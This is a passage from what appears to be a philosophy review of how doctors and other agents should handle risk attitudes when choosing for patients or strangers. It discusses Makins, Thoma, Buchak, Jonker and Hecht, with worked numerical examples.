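A doctor would struggle to apply the distinction in practice, because patients can make the same choice for different reasons. One may prefer Treatment 1 because she thinks it a sensible way to protect her remaining years, and another because she hates having so many of them at stake. Most decision theories that allow different risk attitudes represent only one of these kinds of caution, but Thoma points out that both may play a role in how people choose. If a patient has both, the doctor might have to defer to one and not the other, and the patient may be unable to say how much of her caution is of each kind.

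The doctor could ask the patient Thoma's question in advance: "If I took the gamble and it came off, would you still mind that I had taken it?" If she says no, that is some evidence that her attitude is instrumental. If she says yes, she may be thinking of something else, such as the months of fear while she waits to find out whether she will lose the 18 years. Fear is a bad outcome whatever one's attitude to risk, and a doctor who shares her values should already have counted it. She may also mind that he ignored her wishes, which is a complaint about autonomy. To learn about her attitude to the risk itself, he would have to ask her to set both aside.

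In practice the doctor also has to be careful because he may think his patient is merely cautious when he has misjudged how much she would hate to lose 18 years. Perhaps she has young children and the later years matter more to her than he assumes. Thoma's example excludes this possibility by stipulating that they agree about the value of each year, but real doctors cannot assume such agreement. A preference that looks like an instrumental attitude to risk may be evidence about what she values, and then the doctor has a welfare reason to take it seriously after all.

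The patient can make much of this unnecessary by giving instructions. If she has told the doctor to choose as she would, and he has agreed, he has an obligation to her to do so, whether her caution is a desire, a resolution or a habit. Even the shopper's friend should bring him the lettuce on the left if he asks for that one and she agrees.

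## Treating a patient who wishes her risk attitude were different

Thoma's example doesn't specify whether the patient is content with her attitude to risk. Nicholas Makins (2023) argues in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that this matters. He thinks doctors should defer to their patients' risk attitudes, but only to those the patients themselves endorse.

In Makins's example, a patient has one of two invented diseases, and the doctor cannot tell which. Examplitis is mostly benign and has no symptoms, while caseopathy is severe and disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy but does nothing for examplitis, and it has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it. Makins describes the outcomes in words, and the utilities in brackets are added here for illustration.

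| Option | The patient has examplitis | The patient has caseopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treatment | Side effects, no symptoms (−2) | Side effects, no symptoms (−2) |
| Withhold the treatment | No side effects, no symptoms (0) | No side effects, severe symptoms (−10) |

Withholding the treatment is the riskier choice, even though it may seem cautious, because it leads to either the best or the worst outcome in the table. Giving the treatment leads to the same middling outcome whichever disease the patient has.

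The probability of caseopathy at which the doctor should treat depends on the risk attitude she uses. If the probability is q, withholding has an expected utility of −10q, so a risk-neutral chooser treats when q is above 20%. Under Buchak's rule, withholding is worth −10 + r(1 − q) × 10. A cautious person with r(p) = p² therefore treats when q is above about 10.6%, and a risk-seeking person with r(p) = √p treats only when it is above 36%. Medical decision analysts use thresholds of this kind, but they usually calculate them from expected utility. At a probability of 15%, a doctor who followed the usual calculation would withhold a treatment that the cautious patient would want.

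### From values to risk attitudes

Most medical ethicists accept that a doctor should defer to the patient's view of how good or bad each outcome would be. The doctor explains what the side effects and the disease are like, and the patient judges how much worse one is than the other. Makins calls this the deference principle. He argues that its two usual justifications, respect for autonomy and the duty to promote the patient's well-being, also support deferring to her attitude to risk.

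A doctor who chooses for a patient can respect her autonomy by trying to approximate the choice she would make. This is why advance directives, in which people record their wishes in case they lose the capacity to decide, carry legal weight even if the wishes seem imprudent. Since the patient's choice would depend on her risk attitude as well as her values, the doctor has to consider both.

Makins uses the same two links between a person's preferences and her well-being as Thoma. On what he calls the constitutive view, satisfying her preferences is what makes her well off, and on what he calls the evidential view, her preferences are only a reliable guide to what is good for her. He sees no reason on either view to treat preferences about risk differently from preferences about outcomes.

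### Doctors' own risk attitudes

If doctors do not use their patients' risk attitudes, they may use their own. Makins cites studies of anaesthetists, surgeons and family doctors as evidence that this happens.

For *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'* (2018), Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,568 French general practitioners by telephone. The GPs rated their willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale in four areas: daily life, money, their own health and their patients' health. They were markedly less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own.

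This is the extra caution that Bovens defends. It could also depart from what patients want, but a survey of GPs cannot establish that, because some patients may want a doctor who is more careful with them than he is with himself. The scale also measures how bold the GPs think they are, which may differ from how boldly they prescribe.

In *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* (2016), 345 medical students, residents and faculty chose between safe options and gambles. Of these, 39% never gambled and 34% gambled only to avoid a loss. Doctors who gamble only to avoid a loss might choose differently for the same patient depending on whether they think of a treatment as improving her health or as preventing its decline. The proportion who never gambled fell with medical training. Scores for defensive medicine (ordering tests or treatments to avoid blame) also fell,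 from a mean of 2.1 out of 4 among medical students to 1.6 among residents and faculty. A patient might therefore get more cautious treatment from a junior doctor than from a senior one, for reasons unrelated to her own risk attitude.

Medical training may also attract cautious people. *Looking inside the lab* (2024), a review of economic experiments in health care, describes an experiment by Arrieta and colleagues in which students acted as doctors and chose treatments for patients. Medical students were more risk-averse than other students, and the difference was greater for health than for money.

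The evidence about what doctors do is less consistent. *Systematic Search and Scoping Review of Physicians' Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2023) reports that some studies link doctors' difficulty in tolerating uncertainty to ordering tests and referring patients, while others find no link. Researchers also measure different things. *Therapeutic decisions under uncertainty for spinal muscular atrophy* (2022), the protocol for a study of treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, has doctors state the smallest sure sum they would take instead of an even chance of €400 or nothing. A doctor who says €150 gets a risk-aversion score of 50, because the gamble's expected value is €200. Like a curved utility function, this score mixes her caution with how much a second €200 matters to her compared with the first.

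There is good evidence that doctors differ in their attitudes to risk, and that many are especially cautious with patients. But how much this affects treatment is less certain than Makins suggests.

### Two patients who disown their risk attitudes

A doctor who used the patient's risk attitude instead of his own could still make the wrong choice. Makins describes a patient who always makes cautious choices about her health but dislikes this about herself, because she sees that it keeps her from benefits that require taking risks. A second patient habitually gambles with his health and other things, but considers himself foolhardy and wishes his preferences were different.

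Suppose the first patient has r(p) = p² and a 15% chance of having caseopathy, and wishes she were risk-neutral. A doctor who copies her attitude gives her the treatment, and she suffers side effects to avoid a risk she thinks she should have been willing to take. The second patient has r(p) = √p and a 30% chance of having caseopathy, and he also wishes he were risk-neutral. A doctor who copies his attitude withholds the treatment, leaving him exposed to a disabling disease because of a recklessness he wishes he didn't have.

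Makins thinks it would be deeply mistaken for doctors to defer to these attitudes. He proposes that they defer instead to the attitude the patient endorses on reflection, which he describes as "what they want themselves to want". Philosophers call such attitudes higher-order because they are attitudes towards one's own attitudes. (Economists use "higher-order risk attitudes" to mean the third and later derivatives of a utility function.) On the revised principle, the doctor withholds the treatment from the first patient and gives it to the second.

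Well-known theories of autonomy and well-being support the revision. Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept or try to change them. Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, which explains why a smoker who is trying to quit may not be better off for getting the cigarette he craves. Makins argues that, on the evidential view, a preference someone has examined and endorsed is at least as good a guide to her interests as one she has never thought about.

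The smoker is a convenient example, though, because he has already decided to quit and is trying to. A cautious patient may wish she were bolder in the way that people wish they were more spontaneous, without wanting anyone to act on that wish. Alice Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, distinguishes patients who endorse the risk attitude they already have from those who want to replace it. She agrees that if autonomy and well-being support deference to patients' preferences, they may also support deference to the first group's higher-order attitudes, but she finds this less clear for the second group. Both of Makins's patients belong to the second group, so her doubt applies to the cases for which he revised the principle.

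### Does the revision answer the instrumental objection?

The revision also answers an objection. If risk attitudes are merely instrumental, as Buchak holds, they may be habits that a doctor can ignore, like the lettuce shopper's. Makins's examples of such habits are agonising over decisions and writing lists of pros and cons, which nobody expects a doctor to do on a patient's behalf. He replies that even if a risk attitude is not a desire, a patient can have desires about it, and the doctor can defer to those.

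He also doubts the objection's premise. Sofia Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients*, quotes him as saying that patients with preferences about risky options seem to have desires about the prospects they face. Buchak could accept that patients have these preferences but deny that a separate desire about risk explains them, so the reply has to work even if she is right.

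Choosing for a patient by the risk attitude she wishes she had is hard to justify on the constitutive view of well-being. The cautious patient wants to be a bolder person. A bold choice by her doctor doesn't satisfy that desire, because it leaves her as timid as before. It would satisfy a desire that other people choose boldly for her, but she may not have that desire. She might hope to become braver in time but want the doctor to be careful until she does. Makins conflates the two desires when he explains that we should not simply make the choices patients would make, "because they may not want choices to be made in this way". That is a good reason to ask patients how they want others to choose for them, but it doesn't show that they will want others to use the attitude they wish they had.

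The comparison with habits also applies to a patient's wishes about her risk attitude. An impulsive patient may wish that she wrote lists of pros and cons, but her doctor does not have to write one for her. If the doctor does have to act on a patient's wish to be bolder, risk attitudes must matter more than other habits of decision. They might matter more because they affect which treatment she gets, but they do so whether or not she has any desires about them, so this would also be a reason to defer to the attitude of a patient who had never thought about it.

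The reply is stronger on the evidential view. The cautious patient believes, from a lifetime of experience, that her caution deprives her of benefits she wants. Her belief is some evidence that bolder choices would serve her ends, even if caution was only ever a means to them. The reply is also stronger if the argument is about autonomy, because respecting a person might include respecting her considered view of how to pursue her ends, just as it might include respecting what Bratman calls self-governing policies. Makins has therefore found a reason for deference that does not depend on risk attitudes being desires, but it applies only to patients who have reflected on their risk attitudes.

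### Finding out what a patient endorses

According to PhilArchive, a database of philosophy papers, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published eleven commentaries on the paper, along with Makins's reply, *Defending deference* (2023). In the reply, he focuses on whether his view defers too much or too little to individual patients and on how doctors could put it into practice.

Jasper Debrabander (2023) argues in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* that doctors cannot, in practice, reliably find out which risk attitudes their patients endorse, contrary to Makins's claim that they can. A patient may never have told anyone that he would like to be more careful, and may be unwilling to tell a doctor. If he is unconscious, the doctor cannot ask him.

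Makins anticipated part of this in the original paper. He points out that financial planners, management consultants and governments already measure risk attitudes, and infers that something similar should be possible in health care. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* (2025) gives him some support. It found that patients, carers and staff could engage meaningfully with structured questions about risk and make decisions based on them. They generally tolerated less risk with their health than with money, which supports Buchak's advice to ask about health and counts against borrowing a financial planner's questionnaire.

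These methods measure the attitude a patient has, but the revised principle requires the one she endorses. The doctor could also ask a conscious patient, "Do you wish you were more willing to take a chance like this, or less?" Many people could answer, but their answer might change with their mood or with how their last treatment went. For an unconscious patient, the doctor would have to rely on relatives, who have often seen how she makes decisions but may have no idea whether she approves of the way she makes them. In *Defending deference*, Makins treats the problem as an epistemic challenge to applying his view, and that classification seems right. The patient's actual attitude may be the best available estimate of the one she endorses, but the difficulty of finding out what she endorses does not make her actual attitude the right one to follow.

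Supriya Subramani's commentary complicates the measurement further. She argues that we cannot understand risk attitudes in medicine without considering emotions, since clinical decisions are often emotional. A patient who has just heard that she may have caseopathy might disown her usual boldness, then endorse it again a week later.

### Where reflection should stop

If a doctor should look past the patient's risk attitude to her view of it, it is unclear why he should stop there. Suppose the cautious patient wishes she were bolder but would rather not have this wish, because she suspects it comes from comparing herself with an adventurous sister. This third-order attitude supports her original caution, and she might have a fourth-order attitude as well.

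Few patients will have such elaborate views about their treatment, so the regress is not much of a practical problem. But it does show that a second-order attitude has no authority merely because it is second-order. Because of her sister's influence, the patient's wish to be bolder may be less her own than the caution she wishes to lose. Makins's talk of what people endorse on reflection suggests that the doctor should use whatever attitude, at whatever level, the patient would settle on after thinking it over. But the doctor would then need to know what she would settle on, which is harder to discover than what she wishes now.

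The revision may also be more paternalistic than the simple rule. It counts a preference about risk as autonomous only if the patient has reflected on it, and many patients never have. A doctor could then claim to be respecting a patient's autonomy while disregarding the only preference she had expressed.

In his reply, Makins describes the problem as a familiar tension for theories of well-being and autonomy. A theory that ties them too closely to people's actual preferences has to explain preferences that seem obviously bad for the people who have them, but a looser connection lets the doctor substitute his own judgement. Makins's original paper provides a partial safeguard, because he accepts that people generally have the right to make unwise choices about their own health care. If a competent patient asks for the treatment, her doctor cannot use the revised principle to refuse because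 she wishes she were braver. The doctor is more likely to substitute his own judgement when she cannot speak for herself. He could reduce this danger by departing from her usual attitude only if she had clearly said that she disowned it, and by assuming that she endorsed it if she had said nothing.

### Unreasonable attitudes and mental illness

Patients can also endorse attitudes that most people would think unreasonable. Someone who considers only the worst outcome would take the treatment for caseopathy even if her chance of having it were one in a million, and she might be proud of her caution. A test of reflective endorsement would not rule out her attitude, although Buchak's restriction to reasonable attitudes would.

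Narcyz Ghinea (2023), in *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes*, objects that Makins doesn't define well-being and overlooks that there might be an objective measure of health, which could conflict with what a patient prefers. Ghinea accepts that patients' preferences should always guide clinical decisions, but denies that a doctor should try to decide as if he were the patient. Stephen Hanson (2023), in *Deference, beneficence and the good life*, argues that autonomy and beneficence justify deference only together, because appealing to autonomy alone overstates the value of choice for its own sake.

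Makins leaves this question open. He says that doctors should defer to an irrational preference only if it still has the right connection to autonomy or well-being, and he does not claim to have shown that any does. This is a large gap in a principle for doctors, because they would most like guidance about patients whose attitudes seem extreme. Hanson's proposal would help fill it. If deference needs both justifications, a doctor could decline to follow an attitude that the patient endorses but that plainly damages her health.

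Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a harder test for the revised principle. Many people with OCD judge their checking or washing to be excessive, so they resemble Makins's cautious patient, and the principle seems to imply that a doctor should ignore their caution. But research on how people with OCD handle risk and uncertainty does not make clear how far their attitudes are irrational. A patient may also reject her hand-washing without rejecting her caution about an operation.

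People with OCD may dislike uncertainty itself. A patient who cannot bear not knowing which disease she has might care more about a further test than about whether she gets the treatment. Appel, Mattes and Gerlach (2026), in *The Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty on Indecisiveness*, randomly assigned 154 people with OCD or anxiety disorders to conditions meant to raise or lower their intolerance of uncertainty, then asked them about two decisions in their own lives. The manipulation changed how intolerant of uncertainty they felt at the time but had no main effect on their indecisiveness. The experiment did not test choices between treatments, but it suggests that a doctor who asks such a patient about uncertainty may partly be measuring her state that day.

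Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, think that Makins's approach is ethically fraught in mental health care generally. They prefer a relational account of autonomy, on which people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships, including those with the people who care for them. They worry that a doctor who aims to defer to a patient's risk attitude will be less curious about her other preferences and goals. The two approaches could be combined, since a doctor can hardly discover what a patient endorses without the kind of conversation Wellesley and Tumilty recommend. But Makins's doctor would use that conversation to find out what risk attitude the patient already has, or would have on reflection, whereas on a relational account it may help her form one.

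### What doctors may offer

Abeezar Sarela (2023), in *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms*, points out that both the law and the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, require shared decision-making and consent. In ordinary practice, a British doctor sets out a range of clinically appropriate options and then deliberates about them with the patient, rather than simply giving or withholding a treatment. Sarela concludes that Makins's proposal is about which options the doctor should offer, and that medical norms limit how far a patient's risk attitude can affect that choice.

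This narrows the proposal considerably for patients who can speak for themselves. If professional standards allow both giving and withholding the treatment for caseopathy, the patient can choose using her own risk attitude, or the one she wishes she had, and the doctor doesn't need a theory of deference to let her do so. If the standards exclude an option as too dangerous, a patient's love of risk will not usually make it available, even if she endorses that attitude. Makins's principle would matter most in borderline cases and when a doctor has to choose for someone who cannot take part in the decision.

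The law gives patients' attitudes some role in what doctors must tell them. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery*, doctors have had to disclose material risks, including risks that matter to the particular patient. *Ten years on* (2026), a review of the law since that decision, finds that courts have allowed health professionals to take into account a patient's own willingness to run risks. One example from the courts is a mother who places great value on a vaginal birth and accepts the risks to herself and her baby. She may be more willing to take risks than other mothers, or she may have the same attitude to risk and care more about how she gives birth. The court does not have to decide which explanation is right, but a doctor who had to choose for her in a different emergency would need to know.

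## Choosing for a person whose risk attitude is unknown

A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may not know how the patient makes decisions and may have no instructions or relatives to consult. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes a rule for such cases and gives the example of a man with moderate pain from a shoulder injury. He is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. An acquaintance has to choose between heat and ice without knowing which injury he has or how he feels about risk.

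| Option | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Apply heat | Relief (12) | Intense pain (0) |
| Apply ice | Moderate pain (4) | Mild pain (6) |

Heat has a higher expected utility than ice (6 versus 5), and Buchak thinks the man could reasonably choose either for himself. But she thinks the acquaintance should apply ice, whatever the acquaintance would prefer for her own shoulder. If the acquaintance applied heat, she would deserve criticism even if the injury turned out to be a spasm, and even if the man would have chosen heat himself. She should use heat only if a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

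Buchak's risk principle says that an agent should use her principal's own risk attitude if she knows it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In Thoma's terms, this view is deferential when the principal's attitude is known and required when it is unknown. The principle rules out the permissive view because the agent's own attitude never counts.

Buchak leaves open whether the agent has to know the man's attitude to risk in general, his attitude to health risks, or his view of this particular choice. She also leaves open whether the agent may take the risk just because the agent knows he would accept it, or only if he has consented to it.

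### How cautious the default is

A person who never drives because she might have an accident can be consistent, and so rational in the decision theorist's sense. Buchak thinks she is still unreasonable, because she gives too little importance to what happens if there is no accident. The default for a person whose risk attitude is unknown is the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak has since suggested roughly where the limit lies. She thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. The better half has a weight of r(0.5) and the worse half has the remaining 1 − r(0.5), so

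1 − r(0.5) = 5 × r(0.5), which gives r(0.5) = 1/6.

An agent with this attitude prefers an even chance of a benefit to a smaller, sure benefit only if the uncertain one is more than six times as good. She would give a stranger one extra year of healthy life for certain rather than an even chance of five. For the injured shoulder, heat is worth 12 × 1/6 = 2 and ice is worth 4 + 1/6 × 2, or about 4.3. She therefore applies ice, although anyone with r(0.5) above 0.4 would prefer heat.

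This fixes the risk function at only one probability. One curve through that point, p raised to the power 2.585, gives a rough idea of what the default requires at other probabilities. An agent who used it would switch to heat once the chance of a spasm exceeded about 66%, whereas a risk-neutral agent would switch at about 43%. A doctor using this curve to choose between Thoma's two treatments for a patient she knew nothing about would give Treatment 1, which has a certain loss of 2 years. She would accept a certain loss of up to about 4.3 years to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18 years.

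### Complaints about too much caution

Buchak defends the default by arguing that the agent is justified in choosing an option if, and only if, no reasonable person would reject it as too risky. The most cautious reasonable attitude is the only one that satisfies everybody by this test.

Buchak contrasts risk attitudes with tastes. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance, without knowing whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, can only choose arbitrarily or follow her own taste. If she learned that most people prefer chocolate, she might buy chocolate. But Buchak thinks learning that most people would take a certain risk should not sway an agent who knows that a sizeable minority would refuse it.

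The test counts only complaints about too much risk, but a bold person can also complain about too much caution. Thoma observes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Buchak does not elaborate on what justifies this asymmetry. The stranger in the earlier example could have one year for certain or an even chance of five. If he has the most cautious reasonable attitude, the gamble is worth 0.83 years to him, so he would lose the equivalent of 0.17 years if an agent chose it. If he is risk-neutral, the gamble is worth 2.5 years to him, so he would lose the equivalent of 1.5 years if an agent chose the sure year, which is nine times as much by his own valuation.

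Buchak begins to answer this later in her paper, where she discusses why we should adopt the principle. She holds that an agent owes a person an explanation whenever another choice would have turned out better, and a stronger one if the person ends up badly off. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a man has a pulled muscle or a spasm. If she applies heat and the muscle is pulled, she might explain that heat would have relieved a spasm, but Buchak finds this explanation irresponsible. If she applies ice and he has a spasm, she can explain that heat might have caused intense pain had the muscle been pulled, which seems a good reason. But she owes some explanation even to a person who ends up fairly well off, so she cannot consider only the worst case.

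This gives the agent a reason to be somewhat cautious with strangers, but it doesn't tell her how cautious to be. If she takes the gamble for the stranger and loses, he misses out on one year. If she takes the sure year and the gamble would have paid off, he misses out on four. To justify the sure year, she must therefore give each year missed in the first case more than four times as much weight as each year missed in the second. The default gives it five times as much. A person with the most cautious reasonable attitude would accept this weighting, but the agent has no evidence that the stranger is such a person. Buchak says that nobody could reasonably need more justification in the worse outcomes than the default provides. That is true by definition, because the default is the most cautious reasonable attitude, and a bold person could equally say that nobody could reasonably need less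 than he does.

Some of the example's appeal may also come from the chance that the agent will harm someone she is trying to help, since the man starts in moderate pain and heat could make him worse. Suppose instead that he starts in intense pain and the four final outcomes are unchanged. Heat would then cure a spasm and do nothing for a pulled muscle, while ice would partly relieve either. The risk principle still requires ice, but heat can no longer harm him, and it is less obvious that the agent would deserve criticism for trying it.

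The default can even be more cautious than every reasonable person. Buchak defines it formally by taking, at each probability, the lowest weight that any reasonable attitude gives it, and assumes tentatively that the result is itself a suitable risk function. Suppose that the only reasonable attitudes are Ana's and Ben's:

| | r(0.5) | r(0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/6 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 0.7 |
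| Default | 1/6 | 0.7 |

A gamble gives a 10% chance of nothing, a 40% chance of 1 unit and a 50% chance of 2.2 units. Its value is r(0.9) × 1 + r(0.5) × 1.2, which is 1 for both Ana and Ben but only 0.9 under the default risk attitude. An agent using the default would therefore take a sure 0.95 over the gamble, and both Ana and Ben could fault her for it. Buchak could avoid this result by letting the agent take any gamble that all reasonable people would prefer. This rule fits Buchak's argument better than her formal definition does.

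People do not seem to share a single cautious standard when choosing for others. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves in some contexts and more boldly in others. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, asked people to choose between a lower chance of rescuing more people and a higher chance of rescuing fewer, and found that their attitudes to risk varied widely. Rescuing groups is not the same as choosing for one stranger, and people may choose differently from how they should. But Buchak supports her principle partly by describing how we already approach such choices, so this evidence weakens that part of her argument.

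### Possible future selves

Buchak later defended the principle in an unpublished 2021 manuscript, which Thoma discusses, by comparing choosing for one person with distributing goods among several. The injured man has two possible future selves, one with a spasm and one with a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve the self with the spasm but leave the self with the pulled muscle in intense pain. If we ought to be especially concerned about whoever is worst off in a distribution, the agent should be especially concerned about the self with the pulled muscle, and should therefore use ice.

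The comparison explains the asymmetry assumed in the argument from complaints, since many people accept that the worse off have a stronger claim. However, only one of the man's possible selves will exist. If the agent applies heat and he turns out to have a spasm, nobody suffers the intense pain she risked, whereas some people do end up poor when a government gives the rich more and the poor less.

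Thoma objects that the argument also seems to apply when the agent knows the man's risk attitude. His worst-off possible self would be in just as much pain if he were known to be bold. But under the risk principle the agent should then defer to him, so Buchak needs to explain why the worst-off self's claim no longer counts.

Buchak could reply with a point from her 2017 paper, that a person may shift benefits from one of his possible selves to another, because he is the one who will be worse off if things go badly, but nobody else may do this without his choosing it. His worst-off self would then have little ground for complaint if he had accepted the gamble. This works well if he has asked for the gamble. It is less convincing if the agent merely knows that he is the sort of person who would ask for it, because he has not yet accepted anything. The reply therefore pushes Buchak towards saying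 that the agent needs his consent to take the risk, and not just knowledge of his risk attitude. An agent who knew that an unconscious patient was bold would then still have to be cautious, and the principle would no longer be deferential in many of the cases where deference matters most.

In the abstract of her July 2026 lecture, Buchak (2026) mentions several ways to complete her schema for choosing for others. She has a preferred version but does not identify it there, so it is unclear whether she still holds the risk principle in its 2017 form or how she would answer Thoma.

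### When only a gamble could give someone a decent life

Hecht argues that an agent may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even though it does not maximise that person's expected utility. She thinks the agent needs a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turned out, and that this is easier to find if the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. As Thoma summarises her argument, the agent may take the risk if it could lift the person above the threshold of a minimally decent life, which he is entitled to. If the gamble failed, the agent could tell him that no other option had offered any chance of such a life.

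Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, thinks vulnerability calls for caution. He writes about aid agencies and companies whose decisions affect people in poor countries. For example, a company decides whether a factory has one emergency exit or two, but the workers will be inside if there is a fire. According to Jonker's Participation Principle, there is reason to let the people who bear a risk take part in the decision, if this is feasible and would make the decision properly responsive to their attitudes to risk.

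Asking people about their attitudes and then choosing for them is a poor substitute for letting them choose. Jonker points out that a worker with little bargaining power may pretend to be bolder than he is to get the job, and that a village competing for aid may do the same to make its project more appealing. The decision may also change people's attitudes. Someone who moves from a farm to a factory may come to feel differently about risk, so it is unclear whether an agent should have used the attitude he had before the move or the one he had after.

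If participation is impossible or unreliable, Jonker applies his Vulnerability Veto. Under this rule, if two options have the same expected effect on vulnerable people's well-being, the agent should choose the one with the better worst case. He argues that a single bad shock can trap poor people in lasting poverty, and that living under such a threat already limits what they can do with their lives.

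Suppose an agency must choose a crop for a poor farming family and cannot consult them before the planting season. A minimally decent life requires 10 units of well-being. A hardy crop will give the family 4 units for certain. A new crop has a 40% chance of giving them 10 units and will otherwise give them nothing. Both crops have an expected value of 4. Under Jonker's veto, the agency must plant the hardy crop. On Hecht's view, it may plant the new one, because the hardy crop is certain to leave the family below the threshold.

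The three principles differ more as the new crop becomes more likely to succeed. The last column again uses p^2.585 as Buchak's default.

| Chance of success | Expected value of new crop | Hecht | Jonker | Buchak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | Either crop | Hardy crop | Hardy crop |
| 50% | 5 | Either crop | Either crop | Hardy crop |
| 75% | 7.5 | Either crop | Either crop | New crop |

Jonker's veto is much weaker than Buchak's default because it applies only if other things are equal. He lets an agent choose the option with the worse worst case if it has the higher expected value or the agent has other reasons to prefer it. He says that his veto is compatible with Buchak's principle but applies more narrowly. By contrast, Hecht's permission to choose the riskier new crop could still hold if its chance of success were slightly below 40%, which would make its expected value lower than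 the hardy crop's.

Jonker could reduce the disagreement by accepting a chance of a decent life as one of the "other reasons" his veto allows. He also describes people as vulnerable, roughly, if a bad shock would push them below the poverty line, and this family is already below it. If the hardy crop were certain to give the family 10 units, Hecht's argument for gambling would no longer apply, and both would recommend the hardy crop. They therefore disagree most clearly about people whom no safe option can lift out of poverty.

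For these people, much depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If the family would go hungry at any outcome below the threshold, guaranteeing 4 units does little for them. If 4 units means a hard life and 0 means starvation, a family left with 0 would find little comfort in having had a chance at something better. The utilities should already reflect these differences, so an agent who also appeals to the threshold or to the danger of lasting poverty may count the same thing twice. Hecht has a partial answer, because a person's entitlement to a decent life is a claim against others and need not be reflected in how much well-being that life would give him.

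### The best estimate and the population average

On the deferential view, an agent who doesn't know her principal's risk attitude defaults to her best guess about it. If the principal is a complete stranger, she might have to base that guess on how people in general feel about risk. Thoma describes a proposal about public risks by Tobey Scharding (2021), on which a risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept it.

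Suppose 60% of people are risk-neutral and 40% have the most cautious reasonable attitude, with r(0.5) = 1/6. An agent must choose between a sure 1 unit for a stranger and an even chance of 4 units or nothing. The gamble is worth 2 to a risk-neutral person and about 0.67 to a cautious one. The average value of r(0.5) is 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 1/6, or about 0.37, which makes the gamble worth about 1.47. An agent using either the average attitude or the most common one would take the gamble, but the risk principle requires the sure unit.

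Risk-weighted expected utility is linear in the risk function, so the value that the average risk attitude gives a gamble is the average of the values that people give it themselves. An agent who follows the average attitude therefore does best, on average, by the standards of the people she might be choosing for.

Buchak could object that such an agent takes a second risk with the stranger. There is a 40% chance that he would refuse the gamble, and the agent is risk-neutral about this possibility, since it averages it with the others. Someone who thinks agents should be cautious with strangers will want them to be cautious about this too. The objection has some force, but it supports a default less extreme than Buchak's. She says a "sizeable minority" of objectors should stop the agent from taking a risk, whereas her principle would stop the agent even if only one person in a million would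 refuse it.

The average attitude differs from the default in more than degree. Buchak notes that the typical or median attitude gives extra weight to the very best outcomes as well as the very worst. An agent who adopted it might buy a stranger both insurance and a lottery ticket. People's typical preferences also vary with the situation. Jonker cites survey evidence that people in developing countries, like people elsewhere, tend to be cautious about gains but seek risk when they face losses. If the farming family thinks of any life below the threshold as a loss, the agency's best estimate may be that it would plant the new crop.

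An agent often has partial evidence about a person's risk attitude. For example, the man with the injured shoulder might be wearing a parachutist's badge. A best estimate of his attitude can change gradually with such evidence, but the risk principle requires extreme caution until the agent knows his attitude and complete deference afterwards. The principle could be modified so that the agent uses the most cautious reasonable attitude that her evidence leaves open. This would be Buchak's default if the agent had no evidence, and the man's own attitude if her evidence were complete. The modified principle fits Buchak's thought that we can't subject someone to a risk we are not sure he would take, and it avoids the sudden jump from caution to deference.

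### From one stranger to priority for the worse off

Buchak introduced the risk principle as a step in an argument about how to distribute benefits across a society. The argument uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment associated with John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi assumed that each person would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility, so he concluded that we should maximise average welfare. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign such probabilities and thought that they would choose the society whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other.

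Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but replaces his decision rule. People differ in their attitudes to risk, so she uses the default from the risk principle to choose one attitude for everybody. She compares two policies. The first gives everyone 4 units of utility. The second gives 1 unit to 20% of people, 4 units to 50%, 6 units to 29% and 7 units to the remaining 1%. The second policy's average is 4.01, so Harsanyi's rule narrowly favours it. Under the cautious curve used above, the second policy is worth only about 2.8, so someone using that curve behind the veil would prefer the equal one.

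Buchak calls the resulting position relative prioritarianism. Everyone's interests count, but those of people who are relatively worse off count for more. In a society of two equally large groups, if r(0.5) = 1/6, a benefit to each person in the worse-off group counts five times as much as the same benefit to each person in the better-off group. Buchak describes distributive ethics as "rational prudence on behalf of a stranger whose preferences you don't know".

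According to Buchak, people may set their own attitudes to risk but must use the default attitude when they distribute benefits among others. She thinks this explains why people accept risk in their own lives more readily than inequality in society. In a 1993 study by Eric Nord, subjects who compared distributions of health gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, but most were far less cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak counts this fit with people's judgements as support for the risk principle.

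The future-selves argument can become circular. Thoma points out that if we justify caution towards one person by a principle of fair distribution, we beg the question when we use that caution to show that distributions should favour the worse off. The argument from complaints avoids this circle but gives weaker support for such an extreme default.

Other critics object to the veil itself. Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) that the assumption of equal chances is untenable. Jacob Nebel objects in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that when policies have uncertain results, Buchak's method can recommend a policy that every rational person affected would reject, or one that is certain to produce a worse distribution.

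## Choosing for many people at once, including future people

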